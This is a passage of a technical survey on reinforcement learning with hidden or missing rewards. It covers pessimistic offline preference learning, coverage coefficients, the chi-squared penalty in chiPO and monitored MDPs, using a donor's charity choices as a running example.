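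The second bracket is how much the learner overestimates the policy it chose, and a learner that picks the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate. Suppose the record has 1,000 answers about the food bank and a single thumbs up or down, counted as 1 or 0, about each of twenty charities worth 0.5. At least one of the twenty almost certainly got a thumbs up, so the greedy program funds one that did and loses 0.1 per week. The pessimistic program subtracts a margin of about 0.055 from its estimate for the food bank and more than 1 from its estimate for each of the others, so it funds the food bank.

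*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with online learning, where a system should favour uncertain actions because trying them brings in data. An offline learner gets no such data. The drawback of pessimism is that the learner avoids actions with little recorded data even when they are good.

### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

*Coverage* is how well the available answers pin down the value of a given policy. One common measure compares the policy with the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that produced the recorded actions:

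$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right].$$

A low coefficient means good coverage. If last year's assistant funded a food bank in 90% of weeks, a clinic in 9% and a school in 1%, then always funding the food bank has a coefficient of 1.1, always funding the clinic 11, and always funding the school 100. Greedy methods generally need a number of answers that grows with the largest coefficient of any policy they might choose, which here is 100. Pessimistic methods can do nearly as well as always funding the food bank with a number of answers that grows only with that policy's coefficient, 1.1. If the list of options gains a charity that the old assistant never funded, the largest coefficient becomes infinite, but the food bank's stays the same.

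This measure counts how often an action appears and assumes that each appearance is informative. A second measure uses the features from the linear theory. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the feature differences $x$ that people compared. A policy whose features differ from the reference's by $z$ has the coefficient $\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}$, which is large if the recorded comparisons vary little in the direction of $z$. In the donor's example, the last entry of $\phi_B - \phi_A$ is 0.3, but no answer depends on that feature, so B's coefficient relative to A is infinite. A finite coefficient is a weaker requirement than global observability, because the answers need to span only the difference between the comparator and the reference.

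### Why comparisons need a reference policy

Comparisons reveal only differences in worth, so a lower bound on a policy's worth by itself may be useless. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) illustrates this with two actions that have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them reveals the weight on the second feature but nothing about the weight on the first. The first action's worth depends on both weights, so its coefficient can be arbitrarily large. The difference between the two actions' features is $(0,1)$, which the comparisons cover well, with a coefficient of at most 1.

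A pessimistic learner should therefore maximise a lower bound on each policy's advantage over a fixed reference. The same inequality applies to advantages. The reference's advantage over itself is zero under every reward function, so its gap is zero. This means the learner never does worse than the reference as long as its bounds are valid. For this reason, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) recommends using the distribution that generated the data as the reference.

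Zhu and colleagues' remark that subtracting a reference doesn't change the resulting policy holds for a greedy learner. But a pessimistic learner's choice can change if the reference's worth depends on $u$, just as an added constant can change maximin's choice. With the food bank as the reference, the health programme's worst advantage is $-0.2$, so the learner funds the food bank. With the health programme as the reference, the food bank's worst advantage is $-0.4$, so the learner funds the health programme. Where an answer is missing, a pessimistic learner tends to keep to whatever reference the designer chose.

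### Theorems for preference data

Zhu and colleagues assume that worth is linear in $d$ known features and that people's answers follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring $a$ to $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r^*(a)-r^*(b))})$. The learner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, keeps every weight vector close enough to the estimate, and chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set. With probability $1-\delta$, its shortfall against any policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

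$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda S^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}z_\pi\big\|,$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $S$ limits the length of the weight vector, $z_\pi$ is the policy's feature difference from the reference, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that the designer picks. If the record covers the policy, the bound shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, and no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor. For the health programme measured from the food bank, the second factor is at least $0.3/\sqrt\lambda$ and the first at least $S\sqrt\lambda$. Their product is at least $0.3S$ for every $\lambda$ and every $n$, so the bound never goes to zero.

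The constant $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the possible differences in reward grow. People choose the worse option about once in 150 comparisons if the other is better by 5, and about once in 400 if it is better by 6, so telling a difference of 5 from a difference of 6 takes many answers.

In a four-action problem from the same paper, the greedy learner loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons $n > 1$, while the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, show the same pattern. The greedy learner's estimates converge in the directions that the comparisons cover, but its policy doesn't improve.

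Zhan and colleagues drop the linear assumption and allow any class of bounded reward functions that contains the true one, including neural networks. People compare whole *trajectories*, meaning complete sequences of situations and actions. The learner keeps all reward functions that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one, then maximises the worst-case advantage over the reference. Its shortfall is at most of order $C_r\,\kappa\sqrt{\log N/n}$, where $N$ measures the size of the class and $\kappa$ has the same role as $1/\gamma$. The coefficient $C_r$ is the largest ratio, over all candidate reward functions, of the error about the comparator's advantage to the root-mean-square error on the recorded comparisons. Computing the policy exactly is hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation for practical use.

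When people compare whole trajectories, data that cover each step separately may not be enough to learn the reward. Suppose the program funds one charity in spring and one in autumn, and every recorded year has either the food bank then the clinic, or the clinic then the food bank. Each charity appears in half the records for each season. But if a charity is worth the same in either season, both kinds of year have the same total, so comparing them cannot show which charity is better. Zhan and colleagues prove that per-step coverage is insufficient in general, even when the reward is a sum over steps. The data have to cover whole trajectories, and the coefficient for those can be exponentially larger than the per-step coefficient. If each of 20 steps has a coefficient of 2, a particular sequence can have a coefficient of $2^{20}$, about a million.

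Numerical scores for whole trajectories can be less demanding. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites a 2025 method that converts such scores into estimates for single steps, with a penalty that depends on how well the data cover individual steps. The donor's two kinds of year would get the same score, so the method must need more varied records than hers. The paper also warns that learning may be intractable when the score is a nonlinear function of what happens during the trajectory.

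These guarantees depend on what the learner can represent as well as on its data. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) studies learners that do see rewards. If the designer assumes only that the learner's class contains the optimal policy's long-run values, competing with an arbitrary covered policy can be impossible, even when the best action is clearly better than the others. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the class contains the true reward function.

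### Language models and the chi-squared penalty

When developers train a language model against a learned reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The common choice is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response. Zhu and colleagues saw their theory as a rationale for such penalties. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak. If the new model gives a response 1,900 times as often as the old one, the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of 1,900, about 7.55, while their *chi-squared* penalty grows in proportion to the ratio itself.

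Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. χPO replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio $z$ with $z + \log z$.

The chi-squared penalty works because it matches the uncertainty. If the estimated reward has a typical error of $\varepsilon$ on the recorded responses, its error for a policy $\pi$ is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. The penalty subtracts $\beta C^\pi$, where $\beta$ is a strength that the designer sets. However large $C^\pi$ is, $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi} - \beta C^\pi$ never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$, so the learner cannot gain much by exploiting errors in poorly covered regions. The total shortfall against a comparator $\pi$ is then of order

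$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi} + \beta C^\pi + \varepsilon^2/\beta.$$

If the designer knows $C^\pi$, setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C^\pi}$ reduces the regret bound to order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, the number needed to reach a given bound grows in proportion to $C^\pi$. A designer who doesn't know $C^\pi$ can set $\beta = \varepsilon$, but the bound is then of order $\varepsilon C^\pi$, which is ten times as large when $C^\pi = 100$. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry answers, bounded rewards, and a class of models that contains the best policy under the penalised objective. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

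Huang and colleagues give an example that resembles the donor's problem. The reference policy gives an ordinary response, worth 0.5, half the time. It also gives two rare responses, each on average once in $2n$ draws. One of them is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner's two candidate reward functions disagree about which is which. Every other response is worth 0. With $n = 1{,}000$ comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both candidates then fit equally well, and the learner may adopt the wrong one. If it does, with $\beta = 0.05$, DPO gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time, and χPO gives it about 0.5% of the time. No method can reliably find the good rare response from these data, but χPO stays close to the ordinary one, whose coefficient is 2. A larger $\beta$ would help DPO here (at 0.15 it gives the bad response less than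 3% of the time), but the paper has a more elaborate example in which no value of $\beta$ is enough.

The paper also reports an experiment on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-1b, a small language model. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
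| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the usual setting for DPO, the difference is within the noise. χPO does better when developers train for longer or with a weak penalty. The authors call these results preliminary, and they cover one small model, one task and one rival method.

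The same problem arises without further training. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model drafts $N$ responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. In the example above, ten drafts include the overrated response 0.5% of the time, but 10,000 drafts include it 99% of the time, so drafting more responses makes the result worse. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that the best achievable reward depends on how well the original model covers good responses and on the reward model's average error. Best-of-N can miss that optimum, but a sampling scheme that applies the chi-squared penalty reaches it.

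Other recent papers need far fewer comparisons because they score the learner on reward minus the penalty. This objective is curved, so near its optimum a small error in the policy causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. To come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, the learner then needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ comparisons instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, or 100 instead of 10,000 for $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves this for a pessimistic learner with a KL penalty, and shows that the number must still grow in proportion to the comparator's coefficient. For more strongly curved penalties, such as chi-squared, the bound no longer depends on coverage. The comparator in these results is the best policy under the penalised score, and the penalty keeps that policy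 near the reference.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reaches the $1/\epsilon$ rate with a KL penalty and no pessimism. But according to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), non-pessimistic methods of this kind need either coverage of all policies or a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with $\eta$, the inverse of the penalty's strength. In the example with two rare responses, $\eta$ is 20 and $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so DPO's failure with 1,000 comparisons is expected.

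All these results assume that people's answers reflect a reward function. If people's preferences can be cyclic, a natural target is a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering this policy are not enough to learn it, because the learner must also know how it compares with policies that the data don't cover.

### When the questions were badly chosen

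A guarantee of this kind can be true but nearly worthless. Suppose last year's assistant handed every decision back to the donor, so the record holds a thousand answers about what those evenings were worth to her and none about any charity. A pessimistic program will also hand back every decision. It has no shortfall against the only policy that the record covers, but the donor loses 0.1 per week compared with the food bank and perhaps 0.5 compared with the health programme. Whoever chooses the questions also chooses which policies the program is compared with, so a developer who wanted a good score could ask about only one action.

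The bound does at least show which comparators are missing. In the linear case, $\Sigma$ depends on what people compared, not on what they answered, so a designer can calculate coverage before collecting any answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair of actions whose difference the record covers worst. If the donor's designer adds questions this way, the food bank's gap shrinks towards zero, but the health programme's can stop at 0.6. This difference distinguishes a question nobody asked from one that has no answer. Even without knowing $u$, the designer can also say that ignoring the health programme loses the donor at most 0.4 per week.

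This diagnosis is harder to make for a neural network, which has no fixed list of features. The coefficient $C_r$ in Zhan and colleagues' bound depends on the true reward function, so nobody can calculate it exactly. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that pessimistic learning usually requires knowing the size of the learner's estimation error and the coverage of every policy it considers.

More answers in the same format may not help either. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous either-or comparisons reveal which way people lean on a question but cannot reveal other distinctions behind their disagreement, however many comparisons one collects.

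A more serious failure occurs when the record appears to cover a policy but the answers don't depend on the missing fact. Suppose the donor compares the health programme directly with the food bank thousands of times. She doesn't know $u$ and gives both values even odds, so she answers as if the health programme were worth 0.7. Both charities appear in every comparison, so their coefficients by the counting measure are low. A learner that treats her answers as reflecting true worth will estimate that the health programme is better by 0.1, with a margin of error that shrinks as the comparisons accumulate. Its lower bound for the health programme's advantage eventually rises above zero, although the true advantage is $-0.2$ if $u = -1$. The pessimistic program then funds the health programme every week, and the basic inequality no longer applies because it requires valid bounds.

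## Environments in which some rewards are never shown

So far, each decision has been independent of the others, since funding the food bank this week changes neither next week's options nor what the donor's program can find out. But where a household robot goes now affects what it can do later and whether anyone will be there to judge the result. Reinforcement learning researchers usually model such problems as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and fixed probabilities of moving between states. In the standard theory, the learner sees every reward. In 2024, researchers at the University of Alberta introduced the *monitored MDP*, in which a separate process determines whether the learner sees each reward.

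### The monitor

The separate process, called the monitor, has its own states, actions and rewards. In an example from *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), a button in a corridor switches the monitor on. While the monitor is on, the learner sees the corridor's rewards but receives a fixed penalty at every step.

At each step the learner sees the state of the environment and the state of the monitor, and picks an action for each. The environment produces a reward $R^e$, and the monitor either passes on a number or returns a blank. The monitor's own reward, $R^m$, is always visible. The learner's task is to maximise

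$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(R^e_{t+1}+R^m_{t+1})\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A hidden reward counts as much as a visible one. If the supervisor who scores a robot goes home, the robot sees no more scores, but its task is the same as before.

The donor's problem fits this form if the program can phone her after each week's gift. The monitor's state is whether she is at home, and a call takes a little of her time. She can say what the week was worth if the money went to the food bank (A) or if she made the decision herself (C), but not if it went to the health programme (B).

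The theory assumes that the monitor is *truthful*, meaning it shows the real reward or nothing. This rules out a monitor that always returns zero. But true reports can still mislead if whether a reward is shown depends on its value. Suppose a clinic has good weeks, worth 1, and bad weeks, worth 0, equally often, and the donor reports every good week but only half of the bad ones. Her reports average 2/3, although the true mean is 1/2. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) excludes this case in its formal definition, which requires the rewards shown to average to the true mean.

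### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless problems

Two monitored MDPs are *indistinguishable* if they differ only in the environment's rewards and every policy produces the same records with the same probabilities in both. The set of monitored MDPs indistinguishable from the true one corresponds to the feasible set.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem *solvable* if a single policy is optimal in every indistinguishable version of it, and *unsolvable* if there is no such policy. An unsolvable problem is *hopeless* if every policy is optimal in at least one version, as when the monitor never shows any reward. The donor's problem is unsolvable but not hopeless, because handing back every decision is worse than funding the food bank in all versions. (Partial monitoring uses the word "hopeless" more broadly and does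 apply it to her problem.)

Kazemipour and colleagues count a problem as solvable only if the learner can see every reward under some circumstances. This is stricter than requiring that the learner can work out the best behaviour. Suppose a robot can reach a one-off prize, worth at most 1, only by crossing a snake pit worth $-10$, and the prize's value is never shown. The robot should stay away whatever the prize is worth, but the problem fails their test because one reward is always hidden.

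### The minimax-optimal policy

For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy that would be optimal if every never-observable reward took its lowest possible value. They call this maximin policy *minimax-optimal*, but it is unrelated to minimax regret.

Finding it takes only ordinary planning. The framework lets each hidden reward take any value in a known range, independently of the others, and lowering a reward never makes a policy better. One world is therefore the worst for all policies at once, and the learner just has to solve that world. If $V_\downarrow^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in the worst world, starting from state $s$, the target is

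$$V_\downarrow^*(s) = \max_\pi V_\downarrow^{\pi}(s).$$

The framework is this simple because it ignores anything the learner knows about hidden rewards beyond their range. The donor can say that the health programme is worth either 1.0 or 0.4, but a monitored MDP with rewards from 0 to 1 cannot represent that answer and counts the programme as worth 0. This doesn't change the learner's choice when the alternative is a food bank worth 0.6. If the only alternative were worth 0.3, however, the learner would choose it even though the programme is certain to be worth more.

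The framework also does not account for connections between hidden rewards. Suppose the charity that repeats the treatments (D) is available, and is worth 1.0 if the first programme's benefits fade and 0 if they last. Funding B with probability 5/8 and D with probability 3/8 guarantees 0.625 per week on average, because one does well exactly when the other does badly. This is more than the food bank's 0.6, but a learner that sets both hidden rewards to 0 will fund the food bank.

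### Why optimism fails

Learners usually explore by optimism. They assume that an untried action is good, try it, and lower their estimate if the reward is less than expected. If the reward is hidden, the estimate stays high.

Parisi and colleagues' corridor has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The learner starts near the left end and can't see a coin's value unless it has pushed a button. An optimistic learner starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it walks to the nearer one. It sees no reward there, so its estimate stays high and it takes the small coin every time. It never pushes the button, because doing so has a known loss of reward and its estimate for the coin is already as high as possible.

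Parisi and colleagues replace optimism with systematic coverage. Their algorithm, Directed-E², repeatedly goes to the state-action pair it has tried least, and follows the policy that looks best more often as the counts grow. They prove that it converges to an optimal policy if every reward is visible under some circumstances and certain other conditions hold.

### Monitored MBIE-EB

Kazemipour and colleagues designed Monitored MBIE-EB to work without that last condition. The name stands for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonuses. The learner keeps running averages of all the rewards it has seen and of how often each action leads to each state. It then adds a bonus to everything it is unsure about, computes the best policy for the resulting model, and follows that policy for an episode. For a state $s$ and action $a$, each with an environment part and a monitor part, the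 model's reward is

$$\bar R^e + \frac{\beta^e}{\sqrt{N^e}} + \bar R^m + \frac{\beta^m}{\sqrt{N^m}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The bars mark averages, and the $\beta$s set the size of the bonuses. $N$ counts how often the learner has taken the joint action in the joint state, and $N^m$ counts the same for the monitor's state and action alone. $N^e$ counts only the times the learner took the environment action and saw the reward. A reward that is never shown therefore keeps its full bonus, and a learner with this model alone would return to it forever.

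To prevent this, the algorithm uses the lowest possible reward in place of the environment's part of the formula wherever $N^e$ is zero. It keeps the bonuses for the monitor and for the probabilities of moving between states. Kazemipour and colleagues call an episode based on this model an *optimize* episode.

Pessimism creates a new problem, since a learner that assumes the worst of every reward it hasn't seen may never go and look. The algorithm therefore sets some episodes aside as *observe* episodes. In these, the learner ignores the task and earns an artificial reward for going where an unseen reward might appear. After $n$ tries and $n$ blanks, the main part of this reward is

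$$1 - e^{-b/n},$$

which is the highest chance of seeing the reward that is still plausible. The constant $b$ sets the standard of plausibility. With $b = 3$, a chance stays plausible as long as it would produce $n$ blanks in a row at least 5% of the time. The artificial reward is then 0.63 after 3 blanks, 0.1 after 30 and 0.01 after 300, so the learner gradually loses its incentive to keep trying.

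### The guarantee

Kazemipour and colleagues' theorem covers solvable and unsolvable problems alike. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's policy $\pi_t$ satisfies $V_\downarrow^{\pi_t}(S_t) \ge V_\downarrow^*(S_t) - \varepsilon$, where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, in all but about

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of joint states and actions, $H$ is the longest possible episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. The proof supports this figure when $1/\rho$ is larger than the number of states. When it is smaller, learning how the environment moves takes longer than learning the rewards, and $|S|$ replaces $1/\rho$ in the bound.

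The theorem bounds the number of bad steps rather than the total loss, but it implies a regret bound. Each bad step adds at most a constant to the total shortfall, and each other step adds at most $\varepsilon$. If the designer knows the length of the run, $T$, and sets $\varepsilon = T^{-1/4}$, both contributions are of order $T^{3/4}$, so the total is sublinear. Since the learner and the comparator are both scored in the worst world, the total shortfall is a form of Rustichini regret for problems with many states.

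The bound is too large to be useful as a number. With 10 states, 5 actions, episodes of 50 steps, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, it allows $5 \times 10^{17}$ bad steps before constants are included. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't provide practical settings, and they tuned the bonuses by hand in their experiments.

The factor $1/\rho$ is essentially unavoidable, even in the simple case of a bandit with $k$ levers. A 2004 result by Mannor and Tsitsiklis shows that finding a lever within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ visible rewards. If each reward appears with probability $\rho$, the learner needs on average $1/\rho$ pulls to see one, or about $k/(\rho\varepsilon^2)$ pulls in total. If a donor answers only one call in twenty, her assistant learns twenty times more slowly, whatever algorithm it runs.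 This argument does not cover the other factors, and a better algorithm might reduce the powers of $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### Never shown or only rarely shown

No finite run of blanks proves that the learner will never see a reward. If the donor answers one call in twenty, she has about a 5% chance of missing 60 in a row, and if she answers one in a thousand, she has about the same chance of missing 3,000. However long the run of blanks, it would be unsurprising for some small enough value of $\rho$.

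The theorem seems to have a gap when an observable reward is rarely shown. All the observe episodes come at the start, and their number, of order $|S|^2|A|/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5)$, doesn't depend on $\rho$. Suppose they give the learner a million chances to see a reward that appears once in a trillion tries. The learner will almost certainly miss it, assume the worst, and stop looking. The bonuses in later episodes depend on $\rho$ only through a logarithm, so they add far too few tries to help. But $V_\downarrow^*$ counts the reward at its true value, because it is observable in principle. If the reward is large enough, the learner falls short of the target forever, whereas the theorem allows only a finite number of bad steps. The error in the proof is to treat a reward that hasn't been seen yet as one that can never appear. To repair the theorem, the observe phase would have to last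 on the order of $1/\rho$ tries, and the designer would have to know a lower bound on $\rho$ beforehand.

The version that Kazemipour and colleagues actually ran never stops observing, so this objection doesn't apply to it. After $k$ episodes, about $\log_{1.005} k$ of them have been observe episodes. Roughly the first 1,460 episodes are all observe episodes, but fewer than 400 of the next 8,500 are. Reaching 10,000 observe episodes would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ episodes in all. A reward that appears once in 10,000 tries may therefore stay unseen in any run a computer could complete, unless each observe episode contains many tries.

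A designer who knows how the monitor works can avoid the problem by telling the learner which rewards it can see and how often. In the task described next, where the monitor works 5% of the time, this information reduced the steps needed to find the minimax-optimal policy by 30% on average.

### The Bottleneck task and the benchmarks

The Bottleneck task is a small grid where the learner can end an episode at some gold bars, for a reward of 0.1, or at a treasure chest, for a reward of 1. Stepping on a snake gives $-10$, as does stepping on any of several other cells whose reward the monitor never shows. A button switches the monitor on and off, and the learner loses 0.2 for each step with it on. The minimax-optimal policy takes the shortest route to the treasure that avoids the snake and those cells, and switches the monitor off if it was on at the start. Switching it off is harmless here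 because hiding a reward doesn't change it.

Monitored MBIE-EB found this policy both with a monitor that always worked when on and, more slowly, with one that worked 5% of the time. Directed-E² failed in both cases. Its starting guesses for the unseen rewards were random values near zero and were never corrected, so it kept walking through the hidden cells. When Kazemipour and colleagues started Directed-E² with guesses of $-10$, it could also learn the right policy, but it was slower, especially when the monitor had many states. So its failure with the usual settings is mainly due to its starting guesses.

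When pessimism was removed from the algorithm, the learner visited the hidden cells endlessly. When the observe episodes were removed instead, it did well if the monitor always worked, since one visit to a cell was enough to tell whether its reward was visible. With the 5% monitor, it gave up too early on rewards it could have seen.

Across 48 benchmarks built from Parisi and colleagues' environments and monitors, Monitored MBIE-EB did better than Directed-E² in 43 and about equally well in 5. In all 48, the learner can see every reward under some circumstances, so the results are good evidence that the algorithm explores efficiently but don't show how well it performs when some rewards can never be seen. The evidence on never-seen rewards comes from Bottleneck, where the hidden cells have the lowest possible reward, so pessimism happens to be correct.

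### Unseen treasure

If the hidden cells held treasure, the learner would see the same blanks and avoid those cells just as carefully. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of three directions. Going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the learner never finds out which. After enough tries it stops going left, even if it was collecting treasure every time it went that way.

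With Bottleneck's values, going left is better than taking the gold only if the chance of treasure is above 92%, so caution looks reasonable to anyone without good evidence. But if the snake were worth $-0.1$ instead of $-10$, an 18% chance would be enough, and the pessimistic learner would still never go left, because maximin ignores probabilities. (Minimax regret would go left about 8% of the time with the original snake.)

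The designer's figure for the lowest possible reward can also matter more than anything the learner observes. Suppose one hidden cell lies between the robot and a treasure worth 1. The robot crosses the cell and takes the treasure if the designer enters $-0.1$ as the lowest reward, but stays where it is if the designer enters $-10$ to be safe. Experience with the monitor cannot correct a figure that is too low, because the figure affects only rewards that are never shown.

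One defense of the rule is that a robot that misses a hidden treasure can usually keep working, while one that walks into a hidden danger may not be able to. This is a reason to be pessimistic about irreversible harm, but not to treat every unmonitored room as dangerous.

### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

A learner could instead guess a hidden reward from similar cases. Mohammedalamen and Bowling study a simulated robot that waters plants in a house. If the owner rewards it for watering a dry fern in the kitchen, it can reasonably infer that a dry fern in the hall needs water too, even though nobody is there to say so. Monitored MBIE-EB can't make this inference because it keeps a separate count for every combination of state and action. The watering task also has more than $10^{18}$ states, far too many to count separately.

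Mohammedalamen and Bowling train a neural network to predict rewards from the cases in which the monitor shows them, then use its predictions everywhere. In their first experiment, the robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one, and it can ask to see its reward, which subtracts 0.2. With the reward model, it soon learned to water correctly and stop asking. A second learner counted every hidden reward as zero. Watering a dry plant therefore appeared to be worth 0.8 when it asked and nothing when it didn't, so it never stopped asking. A third learner discarded all experience with hidden rewards and kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

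In this experiment, the robot could see any reward by asking. Mohammedalamen and Bowling also report near-optimal behaviour in some formally unsolvable tasks, where the learner can never see certain rewards. These tasks count as unsolvable because the definition allows hidden rewards to take any value in their range, but the network succeeds because the hidden rewards in them follow the same pattern as the visible ones. When hidden rewards don't follow that pattern, the network *overgeneralises*. For instance, a robot that has learned to water ferns might overwater a cactus in a room without a monitor, and no feedback would correct it.

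The proposed remedy trains several networks and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It samples $N$ reward models, finds the $k$ models under which the policy does worst, and improves the policy's average reward under those. Suppose five of ten models value the donor's health programme at 1.0 and five at 0.4. The programme averages 0.7 with $k = 10$, above the food bank's 0.6, but only 0.4 with $k = 5$. It beats the food bank only when $k$ is at least 8, so the designer can use $k$ to set the level of caution instead of always assuming the worst.

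This works only if the networks disagree where their predictions may be wrong. If all ten have learned the same wrong pattern, no value of $k$ makes the program cautious. Monitored MBIE-EB's worst case covers the truth by construction, while the ensemble is supported by experiments but has no comparable guarantee. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) published a peer-reviewed version of the work under the same title in *Reinforcement Learning Journal*.

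### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

A learner could keep the full comparator if it could check every reward when needed. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for this case. The learner never perceives its reward directly, but at any moment it can run an experiment that estimates the reward correctly on average, though doing so may reduce the reward it earns.

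Kosoy first shows that a condition like this is necessary even when the learner can undo every mistake in the next round. In the example, one of two actions leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the learner never finds out which.

Replacing each hidden reward with its expected value gives every state a value of 1/2, so no policy has any regret. It also weakens the comparator, which is no longer chosen using the true rewards. In Kosoy's example with $\gamma = 0.99$, this comparator collects a discounted total of 50, while one chosen using the true rewards collects 99.5. A policy with zero regret by this measure can therefore miss nearly half of the achievable reward.

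Kosoy's solution is to let reward depend only on the *instrumental state*, which is a complete description of what the learner would observe, and with what probabilities, under every possible course of action. Two situations that no experiment can tell apart are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. The reward of a random mixture of states must also equal the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every continuous reward function of this kind, there is an experiment that always ends and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

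An experiment that reveals the reward may interfere with the task. In one of Kosoy's examples, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to see how many paperclips there are, but this makes the machinery thrash and ruins the paperclips. The machine has to look occasionally to learn which levers work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed.

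The regret bound covers a simpler setting in which the learner sees every state but doesn't know what the states are worth. A robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight, for example, without knowing which metal is heavier, and it can find out by weighing some. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average regret per step, taken over the learner's prior, is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})(D_1+1)(D_2+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

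Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest average duration of an experiment, $\tau$ measures how much the starting state can affect long-run reward, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure the complexity of the class of possible reward functions. If the learner plans over a horizon of about $n = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, total regret grows like $n^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, as in hard partial monitoring games.

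This regret is measured against a policy that knows everything, so the learner has to find unseen rewards as well as avoid unseen harm. However, the bound's assumptions exclude the donor's original problem. If the program can pay for a survey of the villages, $u$ affects something the program can observe, and Kosoy's approach applies. If no action by the program could ever provide information about the villages, the two values of $u$ describe the same instrumental state, and every reward function of this kind assigns them the same reward, even though there is a fact about whether the patients there recover.

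Kosoy admits that the definition doesn't seem to cover an agent that should sometimes sacrifice itself, such as a bodyguard robot whose first duty is to keep someone alive. A robot destroyed while protecting that person can't run an experiment afterwards to check whether it succeeded.

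## Teachers who say "I don't know" and learners who may say it too

A monitor that hides a reward returns only a blank, but a person can say "I don't know", and a learner can find out which questions get that reply. In *Learning from a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994), the learner has to find out everything the teacher knows and also where the teacher's knowledge has gaps.

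### A teacher with gaps

Suppose the learner has to sort possible gifts into those the donor would approve and those she would reject. It knows the *concept class*, the set of rules she might be using. She labels a gift + or − if she knows the answer and ? if she doesn't. She is *consistently ignorant* if she answers ? only when two rules in the class fit everything she does know but disagree about the gift. The learner succeeds if it reproduces all three labels.

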